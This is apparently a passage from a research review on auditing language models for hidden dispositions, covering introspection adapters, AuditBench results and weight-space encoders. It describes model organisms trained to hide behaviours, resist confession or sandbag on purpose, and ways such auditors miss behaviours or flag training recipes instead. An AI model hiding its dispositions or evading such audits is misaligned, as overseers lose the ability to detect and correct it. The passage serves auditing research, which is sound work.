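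However, all these updates have the same form, and training on thousands of updates of one form hardly improved accuracy on another. In another collection, each update came from training on news stories that shared a headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline. After training on 8,760 such updates, it averaged 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news updates, against 1.00 with no adapter, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic updates, against 1.21 with no adapter. Even within the topic family, when Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test updates for each of five base models.

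### Hundreds of labels with more variety

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer but more varied labelled models. Its collection has 682 models in eight categories, including 100 that play harmful characters, 98 that follow a crude rule such as always buying the cheapest home, and 28 that answer some questions correctly only when given a password. Two of the categories overlap heavily, so the models have fewer than 682 distinct behaviours. An introspection adapter learns from these models in the same way as Goel and colleagues' adapter. Further training with DPO then favours accurate reports over invented ones.

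The version of the adapter that Shenoy and colleagues tested on AuditBench was trained on six of the categories, which contain 598 models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The AuditBench models share that base model but have different behaviours and were trained differently, including the training against confession. With the adapter as a tool, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of audits, against 53% with the best other tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that makes the suspect model continue passages of raw text. Part of the success also comes from the agent itself, which succeeds in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone.

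Experiments on Qwen3-14B measured performance separately on new behaviours of familiar kinds and on unfamiliar kinds. As the number of training categories rose from one to seven, the rate of correct reports on held-out behaviours from the training distribution rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, which tests unfamiliar kinds, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving. Adding more models per category made less difference. On the Llama model, training on 40% of the behaviours (roughly 270 models) matched the full set's performance on AuditBench and gave most of its performance on familiar kinds. This would be expected if the effective sample size depends mainly on the number of different groups.

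| Training collection | Labelled models | Base model | Result on held-out behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics, Goel and colleagues | 4,660 | Qwen3-4B | 4.76 out of 5 on new topics, 1.25 on news |
| News stories, Goel and colleagues | 8,760 | Qwen3-4B | 4.22 out of 5 on new headlines, 1.22 on topics |
| Six categories, Shenoy and colleagues | up to 598 | Llama 3.3 70B | 59% of AuditBench audits, with an agent |
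| 40% of eight categories, Shenoy and colleagues | about 270 | Llama 3.3 70B | same AuditBench performance as the full set |

These counts understate how many labelled models a detector built from scratch would need, because the language model's own pretraining has already given it facts about subjects such as the Harlem Renaissance and the ability to describe a habit in a sentence. Shenoy and colleagues found that the smallest possible LoRA adapter, of rank one and attached to a single layer of Qwen3-14B, achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full adapter. Adding one fixed vector to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They conclude that the labels mostly draw out an ability the model already has. Larger models also did better with an adapter. The rate of correct reports on held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters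 to 77.3% for one with 14 billion, while the rate without an adapter stayed below 10% at every size. A small weight encoder starts without this knowledge or ability, and unlabelled pretraining would have to supply a substitute.

On the other hand, an introspection adapter has to pick the right description from all the behaviours a model might have. A disposition detector only answers one yes-or-no question, which should take fewer labels. So the figures of 270 and 4,660 are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of labels an auditor would need.

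Some organisms in the category of rarely shown quirks never displayed their quirk when tested, so their labels were wrong as descriptions of behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters with and without these models and saw no clear difference. Perhaps a few bad labels among hundreds don't matter, in which case the result is weak evidence that bad labels would be harmless to the auditor with 15 organisms. Or the adapter may report what a model's training text was about, whether or not the model behaves that way.

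### The same behaviour with different settings

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released Qwen3-14B introspection adapter on seven models with hidden behaviours and one control (*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*). They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers named the behaviour. The hit rate averaged 0.39 across all eight models. It was 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0.00 for one that switches to French entirely.

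They then retrained the phrase-inserting model with other LoRA settings. The original adapter had rank 16 (its two matrices are 16 entries wide on their thin side) and a scaling factor of 32. The new one had rank 64 and a scaling factor of 256, and it left the last ten layers unchanged. The hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Adapting those layers too didn't help (0.04), so the cause seems to be the rank and scale. But unusual settings don't always lower the hit rate. For a model trained to name former German cities, which then volunteers nationalist history, the hit rate was 0.33 with the unusual settings and 0.00 with the familiar ones.

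The perfect score may be partly due to the released adapter having been trained on the French-phrase dataset. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that dataset in the training part when they reconstructed the default split of the original data, though they could not confirm that the adapter used that split. They were also promoting a rival method, which needs no labelled organisms but does need the suspect model's own fine-tuning data, and they had no comparison on the larger Llama model. These caveats do not explain the drop from 1.00 to 0.10, which occurred when the behaviour stayed the same and only the settings changed.

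When the adapter misses the target behaviour, it usually reports a different one. Over all eight models, 59% of its answers described a distinctive behaviour that was not the target. The control model was trained only on ordinary instructions with human-written replies, which reinforced a harmless trait. When the adapter missed that trait, it mostly invented quirks. Shenoy and colleagues also acknowledge a high false-positive rate. Their adapter reported sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to do it and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that were not. They had no benign Llama models for comparison, so they could not rule out that the adapter was responding to some shared feature of training.

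### Recipe or disposition

A classifier can get a perfect score by recognising how a model was trained. Suppose that every organism in the training set went through a recipe that the controls did not. The recipe leaves a trace of strength $r$ in the embedding and the disposition leaves a trace of strength $d$, in separate directions. The two traces always occur together, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. A penalty on large squared coefficients does, because it makes each coefficient proportional to the strength of its trace. The recipe then accounts for a share

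$$\frac{r^2}{r^2+d^2}$$

of the difference in score between organisms and controls. If its trace is three times as strong, the share is 90%. With the threshold halfway between the two groups, the detector flags every harmless model made by the same recipe and misses every model that acquired the disposition in some other way.

There is evidence that training recipes leave strong traces of their own. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) retrained four AuditBench behaviours on synthetic documents in two ways. The usual method trains the finished chat model directly, while grafting trains an adapter on the base model from before chat training and then adds it to the finished model. Direct training damaged beliefs unrelated to the behaviour. On Qwen3-14B, the directly trained organisms gave a 55% probability that Harry Potter is real, compared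 with 25% after grafting and 1% for the untouched model. Their preferences between pairs of items also became much less consistent. Nutter and colleagues measured answers and activations rather than weights, but a change that large must come from the weights, and a classifier could easily learn it instead of the behaviour.

Even carefully matched controls can differ from their organisms in ways that affect a weight-based classifier. Kane and colleagues trained each control on the same user prompts as its organism, with the same LoRA settings and five passes through the data. But the organisms' datasets had about 7,200 rows and the controls' about 3,600, because the organisms were also trained on examples of good behaviour under supervision. As a result, the organisms were trained for about twice as many steps. This difference does little or no harm to a method that compares how fast two models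 learn a behaviour from new examples, but a classifier that reads weights might separate the two groups by the size of the update alone.

### Controls that would expose a recipe detector

The most direct control is a benign twin for each organism, with the same base model, LoRA settings, number of steps and style of data, but without the disposition. If every organism has a twin, the recipe trace is equally common in both classes, so a classifier can't use it to tell them apart. For an organism made from synthetic documents, the twin could learn from documents about a PRISM-4 with a harmless trait, then go through the same training not to disclose it. Twins double the number of training runs, but one run took Kane and colleagues about two hours on a single H100 graphics processor for an organism with 8 billion parameters, so compute is a modest part of the cost for models of that size.

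The twins should be spread across the recipes. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a separate block of 100 benign role-playing models to the training set reduced the rate of correct reports on AuditBench's more clearly misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect so many similar harmless examples biased the adapter against reporting harm, and suggest mixing harmful and benign behaviours within each category.

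Held-out tests check whether a detector works on behaviours or training recipes it hasn't seen, which twins can't do. For a detector of misalignment in general, the auditor should leave out all the models with one behaviour, train on the rest, and repeat this for each behaviour. The result depends heavily on whether the behaviour left out is another topic or another kind of behaviour, as the drop from 4.76 to 1.25 in the experiments of Goel and colleagues shows. For a detector of a single disposition, the auditor can hold out a recipe instead, for example by training on the AuditBench organisms made from synthetic documents and testing on those made from demonstrations. Grafted organisms would provide another test, with the same intended behaviour and milder side effects. The auditor should first check that they show the behaviour, because grafting also weakened it. On the Llama model, the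 average score for showing it was 42.5 out of 100, compared with 74.6 for the usual training.

A test on a new base model is the hardest to arrange. An introspection adapter fits only the base it was trained with, so the results on AuditBench don't show how well the method works on other bases. A weight-reading detector could in principle be trained on the Llama organisms and tested on the Qwen ones, if its encoder accepts both architectures. A suspect model may also have acquired its disposition before the fine-tuning that the auditor can isolate. Shenoy and colleagues imitated this case by starting from a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour. They built two categories of organisms on top of it, harmful characters and backdoors, and trained the adapter only on those. They tried this with two behaviours, and the rate of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to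 10% for the other.

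## Contrastive pretraining on small model zoos

Unlike an introspection adapter, a small weight encoder has to learn about weights from unlabelled networks. Schürholt and colleagues introduced contrastive pretraining for this purpose in 2021, using networks millions of times smaller than those the auditor examines.

The smallest zoo from Schürholt and colleagues contains 1,000 networks that classify 4×4-pixel greyscale images of four Tetris shapes. Each network has 16 inputs, five hidden neurons with tanh activation and four outputs. There are no biases, so each network has 16·5 + 5·4 = 100 weights. The networks differ only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. The researchers saved each network after each of 75 epochs, or passes through the training data.

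They also trained zoos of image classifiers with 2,464 parameters, mostly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Four public zoos supplied about 30,000 networks each, with 4,970 parameters per network and nine checkpoints (saved versions) from each training run.

### From neurons to an embedding

The encoder multiplies each neuron's weights by a learned matrix to produce one vector per neuron, called a token. If a token represents a neuron's incoming weights, a Tetris network becomes nine tokens, five for the hidden neurons and four for the outputs. The encoder adds a learned position code to each token, marking its place in the network. It also adds a compression token, which starts out the same for every network.

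A transformer then processes the ten tokens. In each layer, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the compression token and multiplies it by another learned matrix to produce the embedding $z$.

The position codes make the encoder sensitive to neuron order, so two orderings of the same network get different embeddings at first, and only training can make those embeddings similar. The encoder also works with only one architecture, a limit that Schürholt and colleagues later relaxed with SANE.

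### Two views of one network

Contrastive learning compares two altered versions, or views, of each network. Schürholt and colleagues made these views by reordering the hidden neurons and, with probability one half, setting a random stretch of 3% to 30% of the weights to zero. In some experiments they also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, but it gave inconsistent results and they dropped it.

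They decided against rescaling neurons because further training would change a rescaled network differently from the original, whereas a network with reordered neurons would train the same way. This difference matters little for a disposition label, which describes what the finished network does.

Erasing is more worrying for an auditor. Training pulls the embeddings of the two views together, so the encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between them. If a hidden behaviour depends on a few weights in one layer, many pairs will have those weights in one view and zeros in the other, and the loss will reward the encoder for giving both views the same embedding. Information about a model's accuracy probably survives this better, since many weights contribute to accuracy.

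### The contrastive loss

The loss for this training is NT-Xent, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. A batch of $B$ networks gives $2B$ views. A small extra network, the projection head, maps each embedding $z_i$ to a vector $u_i$, and the loss compares these vectors by their cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_j)=\frac{u_i^{\top}u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

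which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\sum_{(i,j)}-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_j)/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_k)/T)},$$

where each pair $(i,j)$ consists of two views of the same network and $k$ runs over all the other views in the batch. The numerator grows as the two views become more alike. The denominator also contains the views of every other network, so the loss falls when those become less alike. The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

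If a batch has two networks, with a similarity of 0.9 between views of the same network, 0.1 between views of different networks, and $T = 0.5$, the fraction for each view is $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8}+2e^{0.2})$, or 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. An encoder that gave all four views the same vector would get a fraction of one third and a loss of 1.10. In the experiments a batch held 500 items, so the encoder had to distinguish each view's one partner from 998 views of other items.

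Those 998 can include other networks with the same disposition, since the loss doesn't use labels. It pushes two deceptive models apart just as it pushes apart a deceptive model and a harmless one. The two deceptive models can still end up on the same side of a probe's threshold, but the loss doesn't encourage this.

Schürholt and colleagues combined this loss with reconstruction. A second transformer, the decoder $h$, tries to restore the weights $\theta_i$ from the embedding, and the reconstruction loss is the average squared error over $M$ networks,

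$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert \theta_i-h(z_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The total loss is $\beta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}+(1-\beta)\mathcal{L}_c$, where $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The projection head and the decoder are used only during pretraining, and the probe takes $z$ alone as input.

### Contrast, reconstruction and the probes

To test the embeddings, Schürholt and colleagues fitted linear probes for properties such as a network's accuracy on its test images, the checkpoint's epoch and the F-score for each Tetris shape, which measures how well the network recognises that shape. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation between test networks that a probe explains. It is 100% for perfect prediction, 0% for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The choice of pretraining loss made a large difference on the Tetris zoo.

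| Pretraining loss | Reconstruction of test networks | Probe for accuracy | Probe for F-score on the third shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast alone | none | 90.8% | 74.4% |
| Reconstruction alone | 96.1% | 68.9% | 33.0% |
| Reconstruction and contrast | 84.1% | 90.2% | 69.4% |
| Reconstruction and attraction only | 95.9% | 69.9% | 32.5% |

An embedding that reconstructs the weights almost perfectly can thus be a poor basis for a probe. Reconstruction trains the encoder to record every weight and the order of the neurons, even though that order doesn't affect accuracy. The embedding may well contain the information about accuracy, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

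The last row comes from a variant that pulls the two views of a network together without pushing different networks apart. Its probes were hardly better than those of reconstruction alone, so on this zoo, pulling reordered copies together does not explain the gain from contrastive training. One possible reason is that the projection head can minimize this loss by mapping every network to the same vector, leaving the embedding unchanged. On some larger zoos, this variant did better than the full contrastive loss. Schürholt and colleagues tried both on every zoo and reported the better one, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

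Another experiment varied the augmentations and measured how well the decoder restored the weights of test networks.

| Augmentation | Reconstruction alone | Reconstruction and contrast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| Noise | 88.8% | 59.4% |
| Erasing | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Reordering | 95.5% | 72.9% |
| Reordering and noise | 95.6% | 81.9% |
| Reordering and erasing | 96.1% | 84.1% |

Reordering improved reconstruction more than either of the other alterations, and without it the encoder soon began to overfit. However, the previous table shows that reconstruction scores predict probe performance poorly. In a comparison of architectures, a plain feed-forward encoder trained with the combined loss reconstructed none of the variation in the test networks' weights (0.0%), yet a probe trained on its embedding to predict accuracy scored 85.3%. The augmentation experiment therefore doesn't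 show how much reordering helps a probe or how many labels it saves.

The symmetry is also unusually easy to learn in the Tetris zoo. Its networks have five hidden neurons, which can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, and the experiment used 120 permutations, presumably all of them. The networks with 2,464 parameters have convolutional layers of eight, six and four channels and a hidden layer of 20 neurons, which can be ordered in about $1.7\times10^{27}$ ways. An encoder for these networks has to generalise from a tiny sample of orderings.

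### Simple statistics as a rival

Earlier researchers had predicted accuracy from the mean, variance and quintiles of the weights in each layer. These statistics need no pretraining and are exactly invariant to reordering.

On the Tetris zoo, a probe on the statistics predicted accuracy with an $R^2$ of 86.9%, compared with 90.2% for the embedding trained with the combined loss and 49.1% for the raw weights. On the MNIST zoo in which only the seed varies, the statistics reached 98.7% and the embedding 98.9%. Networks trained with identical settings develop in much the same way, and the size of their weights indicates how far training has gone. The probes covered checkpoints from every epoch, so much of what they predicted may have been training progress, whereas a probe for a disposition has to distinguish between models that have all finished training.

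The embedding did better on less obvious properties. It beat the statistics by 8 to 13 percentage points in predicting F-scores on the four Tetris shapes. On the four public zoos, where the training settings also vary, the statistics predicted accuracy with an $R^2$ of 79% to 83%, while the embedding reached 91% to 96%. This is the paper's best evidence that pretraining captures something a simple summary of the weights misses.

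Pretraining also loses information. In the public MNIST zoo, a probe on the raw weights identified the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusted the weights in training) for 76.7% of networks, while a probe on the embedding identified it for 66.4%. For the method that set the starting weights, the figures were 94.6% and 80.6%. All the networks in this zoo started from one seed, which makes such properties easy to read from the raw weights, and nothing in pretraining required the encoder to preserve them. Pretraining could lose information about a model's disposition in the same way.

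Schürholt and colleagues fitted all these probes on many labelled examples, using the same 70% of each zoo that they had used for pretraining. For the Tetris zoo, that is 700 networks with 75 checkpoints each, or 52,500 labelled examples. For a public zoo, it is about 21,000 networks and 189,000 examples. Checkpoints from the same run are similar, however, and if their correlation were 0.8, the 52,500 Tetris examples would provide only as much information as about 870 independent ones. The paper shows that contrastive embeddings contain useful information, but it doesn't show that they reduce the number of labels needed, because it has no curve of performance against the number of labels.

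The least-squares formula given earlier allows a rough guess at the missing curve. The Tetris embedding has 50 entries, and the statistics have about 14. The guess assumes that the published scores are what each probe would reach with unlimited labels, that the auditor has one checkpoint per network, and that the formula's other assumptions hold. The statistics would then do better up to about 160 labelled networks, and the embedding would do better beyond that.

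A shorter embedding would close much of this gap. When Schürholt and colleagues cut the embedding to 20 entries, the purely contrastive version still predicted accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.895, while reconstruction alone fell to 0.600. By the same rough calculation, the 20-entry embedding would overtake the 14 simple statistics at about 45 labelled networks. With 30, its $R^2$ would be about 0.66, against 0.75 for the statistics. A penalty on large coefficients would change these numbers, perhaps by a lot. But it seems quite possible that an auditor with 30 labelled models would do better with the statistics than with the pretrained encoder, and the experiment to settle this for the Tetris zoo would take little compute.

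### Shared seeds and unfamiliar zoos

Schürholt and colleagues also trained several MNIST zoos to test how starting weights affect the results. When every network started from the same seed and only the training settings varied, the decoder reconstructed test networks with an $R^2$ of 72.9%. When each network had a different random seed, the $R^2$ was 37.2%. Probes on the raw weights of the random-seed networks predicted accuracy worse than always guessing the average would.

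Models fine-tuned from one language model resemble the shared-seed zoo because they also share a starting point. This should make the auditor's task easier if the suspect model comes from the same base. It also makes shortcuts more likely, since the networks in the shared-seed zoo visibly clustered by activation function and initialization method.

In a harder test, Schürholt and colleagues applied the encoder and probe from one public zoo to networks trained on different images. The probe predicted each network's generalisation gap, the difference between its accuracy on its training images and on new ones. They scored the predictions by Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association. Within the same zoo, the embeddings averaged 0.43 and the statistics 0.35. Across the twelve pairs of different zoos, the averages were 0.13 and 0.14.

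Results varied widely around the average. The embeddings scored 0.27 and the statistics 0.10 in transfer from Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing) to CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals), but the embeddings scored 0.10 and the statistics 0.27 from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to Fashion-MNIST. The statistics predicted the epoch better than the embeddings in transfer from MNIST to all three other zoos, for example scoring 0.41 against 0.16 on CIFAR-10.

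Each encoder in this test was pretrained on only one zoo. Schürholt and colleagues presume that pretraining on several kinds of data would help, and an auditor could include unlabelled models that resemble the suspects. But the encoders lost their advantage over simple statistics on networks from a population they weren't pretrained on, and a suspect model is likely to come from such a population.

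Kendall's $\tau$ also ignores a constant error in the scores, which an auditor has to account for. Schürholt and colleagues expected such an error because the zoos have different ranges of accuracy. The probe for accuracy from the MNIST zoo had an $R^2$ of −137% on the SVHN zoo, so its predictions were much worse than guessing the average. A detector that ranks unfamiliar models fairly well can still flag nearly all or none of them if its threshold comes from the old population. The auditor could use unlabelled models to reset the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of them, but would need labels to know how many of those flags are right.

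### Cutting the labels to 500

*Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability* (Dordevic, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, varied the number of labels. Its meta-models are networks that take another network's weights as input. Dordevic wanted interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their answers, to need fewer labels, because each one may take a researcher's time. Dordevic had no suitable collection of such labels, so the thesis uses easier tasks instead.

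The pretraining task is to fill in missing weights. Dordevic cut each network's weights into chunks of eight, hid each chunk with a probability of 20%, and trained a transformer to predict the hidden values from the rest. Some layers have much larger weights than others, so the loss divides the squared error in each layer by the typical variance there,

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert m_l\odot(\theta_l-\hat\theta_l)\rVert^2}{\sigma_l^2},$$

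where $\hat\theta_l$ is the prediction for layer $l$, $m_l$ is 1 for hidden weights and 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\sigma_l^2$ is the variance and $C$ keeps the total on its original scale. For a long time the transformer predicted little more than the average weight. Then, after about 80 epochs on one zoo and 170 on another, the loss dropped suddenly. Without reordered copies of the networks, the transformer overfitted and no such drop occurred.

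One set of tasks used an MNIST zoo in which both the training settings and the seeds vary. The other used 7,477 networks that Dordevic trained for the thesis. Each network was trained to recognise nine of the ten digits, and the meta-model had to predict which digit was left out. The nine outputs were always in numerical order in the easy version, but Dordevic shuffled them in the hard version. Predicting the missing digit is the task most like detecting a disposition, because the label comes from how the network was made and describes a specific thing it can't do.

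Dordevic pretrained the meta-model on 6,000 samples from the MNIST zoo and 4,500 of the missing-digit networks, then replaced its last layer and trained the whole model on labelled networks. One set of experiments used 500 labelled samples that were not used in pretraining. The other used all the samples, 6,500 for the MNIST zoo and 5,000 for the missing digits. The first three rows below give $R^2$, and the rest give accuracy.

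| Task | 500 labels, no pretraining | 500 labels, pretrained | All labels, no pretraining | All labels, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.978 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.393 | 0.688 | 0.798 | 0.829 |
| Epoch | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.357 |
| Activation function | 0.730 | 0.781 | 0.828 | 0.837 |
| Starting method | 0.656 | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.722 |
| Missing digit, shuffled outputs | 0.208 | 0.302 | 0.378 | 0.400 |
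| Missing digit, ordered outputs | 0.635 | 0.458 | 0.938 | 0.845 |

When predicting accuracy, a pretrained meta-model given 500 labels did nearly as well as an unpretrained one given 6,500, about thirteen times as many. Pretraining closed 90% of the difference between the unpretrained meta-models given 500 and 6,500 labels. It closed 73% for the generalisation gap, 55% for the missing digit with shuffled outputs, and only 2% for the epoch. The benefit varies so much by task that none of these figures can be applied to detecting a disposition.

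Pretraining lowered accuracy on the easy version of the missing-digit task, from 64% to 46% with 500 labels. Dordevic suspects that the unpretrained meta-model used a regular pattern in the last layer, and that pretraining made it rely less on that pattern. An implanted behaviour may also leave a simple trace in one place. If so, a broadly pretrained encoder could be worse at finding it than a classifier trained from scratch.

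Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. With about 500 test samples, the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. The drop for the starting method is within that range, and the gain for the activation function is borderline. The gain for the shuffled missing digit, from 21% to 30%, is more than three standard errors. Dordevic tuned the training settings for the unpretrained meta-model and reused them for the pretrained one, so the comparison, if anything, favours training from scratch.

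The labelled set of 500 is still much larger than 30, although the MNIST samples could come from as few as 100 runs because they include five checkpoints from each. The gains were mostly larger with 500 labels than with the full set, so they might grow further with 30. But Dordevic retrained the whole meta-model on the labelled networks, which would be risky with 30 examples. Training a small probe on a frozen encoder is the more natural choice at that size, but the thesis doesn't test this.

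With many labels, by contrast, training the whole network works better than using a frozen embedding. Dordevic trained a network much like the encoder of Schürholt and colleagues directly on the public MNIST zoo, with labels for about 21,000 networks and no pretraining. It predicted accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.99, against 0.95 for the probe on the pretrained embedding, and identified the optimiser for 99.7% of networks, against 66.4%. The two encoders divided up the weights slightly differently, but this is hardly enough to explain a gap of 33 percentage points. The weights therefore contained the information, but the frozen embedding had lost most of it or stored it in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract.

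Dordevic also briefly tried adding the NT-Xent loss to masked pretraining. The reconstructions were unsatisfactory, and results on the labelled tasks did not improve. Dordevic says the attempt needed more careful tuning, so it is only weak evidence against combining the two.

Dordevic also compared reordered copies with new labelled networks. This experiment used the missing-digit task without pretraining, and trained meta-models on 500 networks, on 500 with ten reorderings of each, on 500 reordered afresh in every epoch, and on 5,000 with and without fresh reorderings. The copies reduced overfitting. But as the theory of augmentation predicts, 5,000 different networks gave a lower validation loss than 500 expanded to about that number with reordered copies, and the larger set also did better when both were reordered afresh.

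### Imperfect invariance to reordering

Contrastive pretraining is supposed to make an encoder's output independent of the order of the neurons. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies methods that generate new network weights, including a later version of the hyper-representation method that samples embeddings and decodes them into networks. The paper also tests whether the encoder's output depends on neuron order, using that version's released autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) for classifiers of house numbers.

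Zeng and colleagues reordered the hidden neurons of a trained network, passed the original and reordered networks through the autoencoder, and compared the predictions of the two reconstructions. The reconstructions could have their neurons in different orders and still pass the test, because it compared only their predictions. If the autoencoder treated all orderings alike, the two reconstructions would have the same accuracy and make the same mistakes.

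In fact their accuracies differed by 6.01 percentage points on average. For comparison, the average difference between the original networks in the zoo was 12.72 points, so reordering one network's neurons mattered about half as much as choosing another network. Zeng and colleagues also measured the overlap in mistakes,

$$\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of test images that the two reconstructions get wrong. The overlap was 0.62. If each reconstruction made 1,000 mistakes, they would have about 765 in common.

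A repeat of the test used another symmetry. In a tanh network, flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron leaves the output unchanged. The accuracy difference was similar, at 5.82 points, but the overlap in mistakes fell to 0.19. This is less surprising, since the pretraining used reordered copies and no sign-flipped ones. An encoder learns at most the symmetries in its augmentations, so an auditor who relies on augmentation has to list every symmetry of the architecture.

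The loss probably explains the failure on reordering. NT-Xent compares the projection head's output vectors $u$, while the decoder and the probe take the embedding $z$ as input. Reconstruction requires $z$ to record the order of the neurons, because the decoder has to put each weight back in its place. The projection head can then discard the order, which satisfies the contrastive loss but leaves $z$ as sensitive to the order as before. This sensitivity alone would not have changed the decoded networks' answers in this test. The answers did change, so reordering must have altered the embedding in other ways too.

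This is a serious defect in a generator, because every weight it produces affects the resulting network. Augmentation can even make generation impossible. Zeng and colleagues also examined HyperDiffusion, which generates networks that represent 3D shapes. When they added a single random reordering to its training data, it no longer produced recognisable shapes.

A detector needs much less from its encoder because it never has to restore weights, and a change in the embedding affects its classification only if it moves the probe's score across the threshold. Zeng and colleagues did not fit probes, so their result doesn't show how often that would happen. Probes scored well on the Tetris zoo and the public zoos, which suggests that they can work with embeddings that are only roughly invariant, at least when trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled networks. With that many examples in random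 orders, a probe can learn to rely little on directions that vary with the order.

Thirty labelled models are probably too few for the probe to learn to ignore the order of the neurons. If that order shifts the embeddings a lot, the probe may rely on ordering differences that happen to correlate with the disposition in those thirty models. Adding reordered copies of the labelled models would then help, because each copy has a different embedding but the same label, which trains the probe to ignore differences caused by ordering.

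The auditor can also measure the problem without any labels, by reordering one suspect model 100 times and checking how much the detector's scores vary. If they vary widely, averaging the 100 scores reduces the variance due to ordering to a hundredth. This takes 100 passes through the encoder and no further training.

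## Pretraining on public models and collections of adapters

Each encoder in the last section handles one architecture with a few thousand weights. Public models have many architectures, and some have millions of times more weights. To pretrain on them, an auditor needs an encoder whose input doesn't grow with the model.

### Cutting a model into tokens

*Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) proposed an encoder of this kind, SANE (Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings). SANE treats a model's weights as a long sequence of short vectors, or tokens. In each layer, it puts the weights that feed each output channel into a row, cuts the row into tokens of fixed length $d$, and pads the last token with zeros. A layer with $c$ output channels and $r$ weights per channel gives $c\lceil r/d\rceil$ tokens.

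For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, the token length was 288. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and filters of 3×3 pixels has 64·9 = 576 weights per output channel. These fill two tokens, so the layer becomes 64·2 = 128 tokens. The whole network becomes about 50,000 tokens. Each token comes with its position in the network, the number of its layer and its position within that layer.

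Pretraining uses random windows of 256 or 512 consecutive tokens, so the memory it needs depends on the window and not on the model. The encoder turns each token into 128 numbers, and the loss combines reconstruction and contrast as in the 2021 method. To embed a whole model, SANE encodes it chunk by chunk and averages the $N$ token embeddings,

$$\bar z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n .$$

The result has 128 entries whether the model has 50 tokens or 50,000. A probe on 128 entries needs 641 independent labelled models by the earlier rule for plain least squares, though a penalty on large coefficients could reduce this a lot.

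Averaging the token embeddings may hide what the auditor is looking for. If a behaviour depends on 500 of 50,000 tokens, the averaged embedding changes by only 1% of the average change in those tokens. On a zoo of small MNIST classifiers, a probe on the full sequence of token embeddings predicted the generalisation gap with an $R^2$ of 46.1%, against 40.2% for a probe on the average. But the full sequence grows with the model, and for Llama 3.3 70B it would have about 31 billion entries, far too many for a probe trained on 30 labels.

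SANE also puts every model into canonical form by aligning it to a reference network. With this alignment the reconstruction loss on test networks was 0.082, and without it 0.167. Adding random reorderings to the training of aligned networks left the test loss at 0.082. Reordered copies therefore seem to add nothing to reconstruction once the models are aligned. (Aligned weights may simply be easier to restore, so the lower loss needn't mean a better embedding for a probe.)

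Schürholt and colleagues tested the embeddings with linear probes and compared the results with those from the simple per-layer statistics that had performed about as well as the 2021 encoder. The table gives the $R^2$ for the generalisation gap.

| Zoo | Weights per network | Statistics | SANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 2,500 | 39.3% | 40.2% |
| SVHN | about 2,500 | 71.1% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small networks | about 12,000 | 90.9% | 77.2% |
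| STL-10, small networks | about 12,000 | 85.8% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | about 12 million | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | about 12 million | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | about 12 million | 70.4% | 69.9% |

SANE clearly scales to ResNets about a thousand times larger than the biggest of the small networks, but it's much less clear that pretraining adds anything to the statistics. SANE and the statistics do about equally well on the ResNets. On the STL-10 zoo (photographs in ten classes), SANE did far worse, with an $R^2$ for accuracy of 30.5% against 91.9% for the statistics.

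Schürholt and colleagues also applied an encoder pretrained on Tiny ImageNet ResNets to public ResNets and VGGs, another family of image classifiers. The spread of the token embeddings within layers, averaged over each model, correlated with accuracy. They suggest this is because deeper networks have more layers with a large spread and are usually more accurate. A detector could similarly pass a test on public models by picking up an obvious feature that happens to correlate with the label.

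All of these models process images, and the probes were trained on each zoo's full training split, so the results don't show how well the probes work with few labels.

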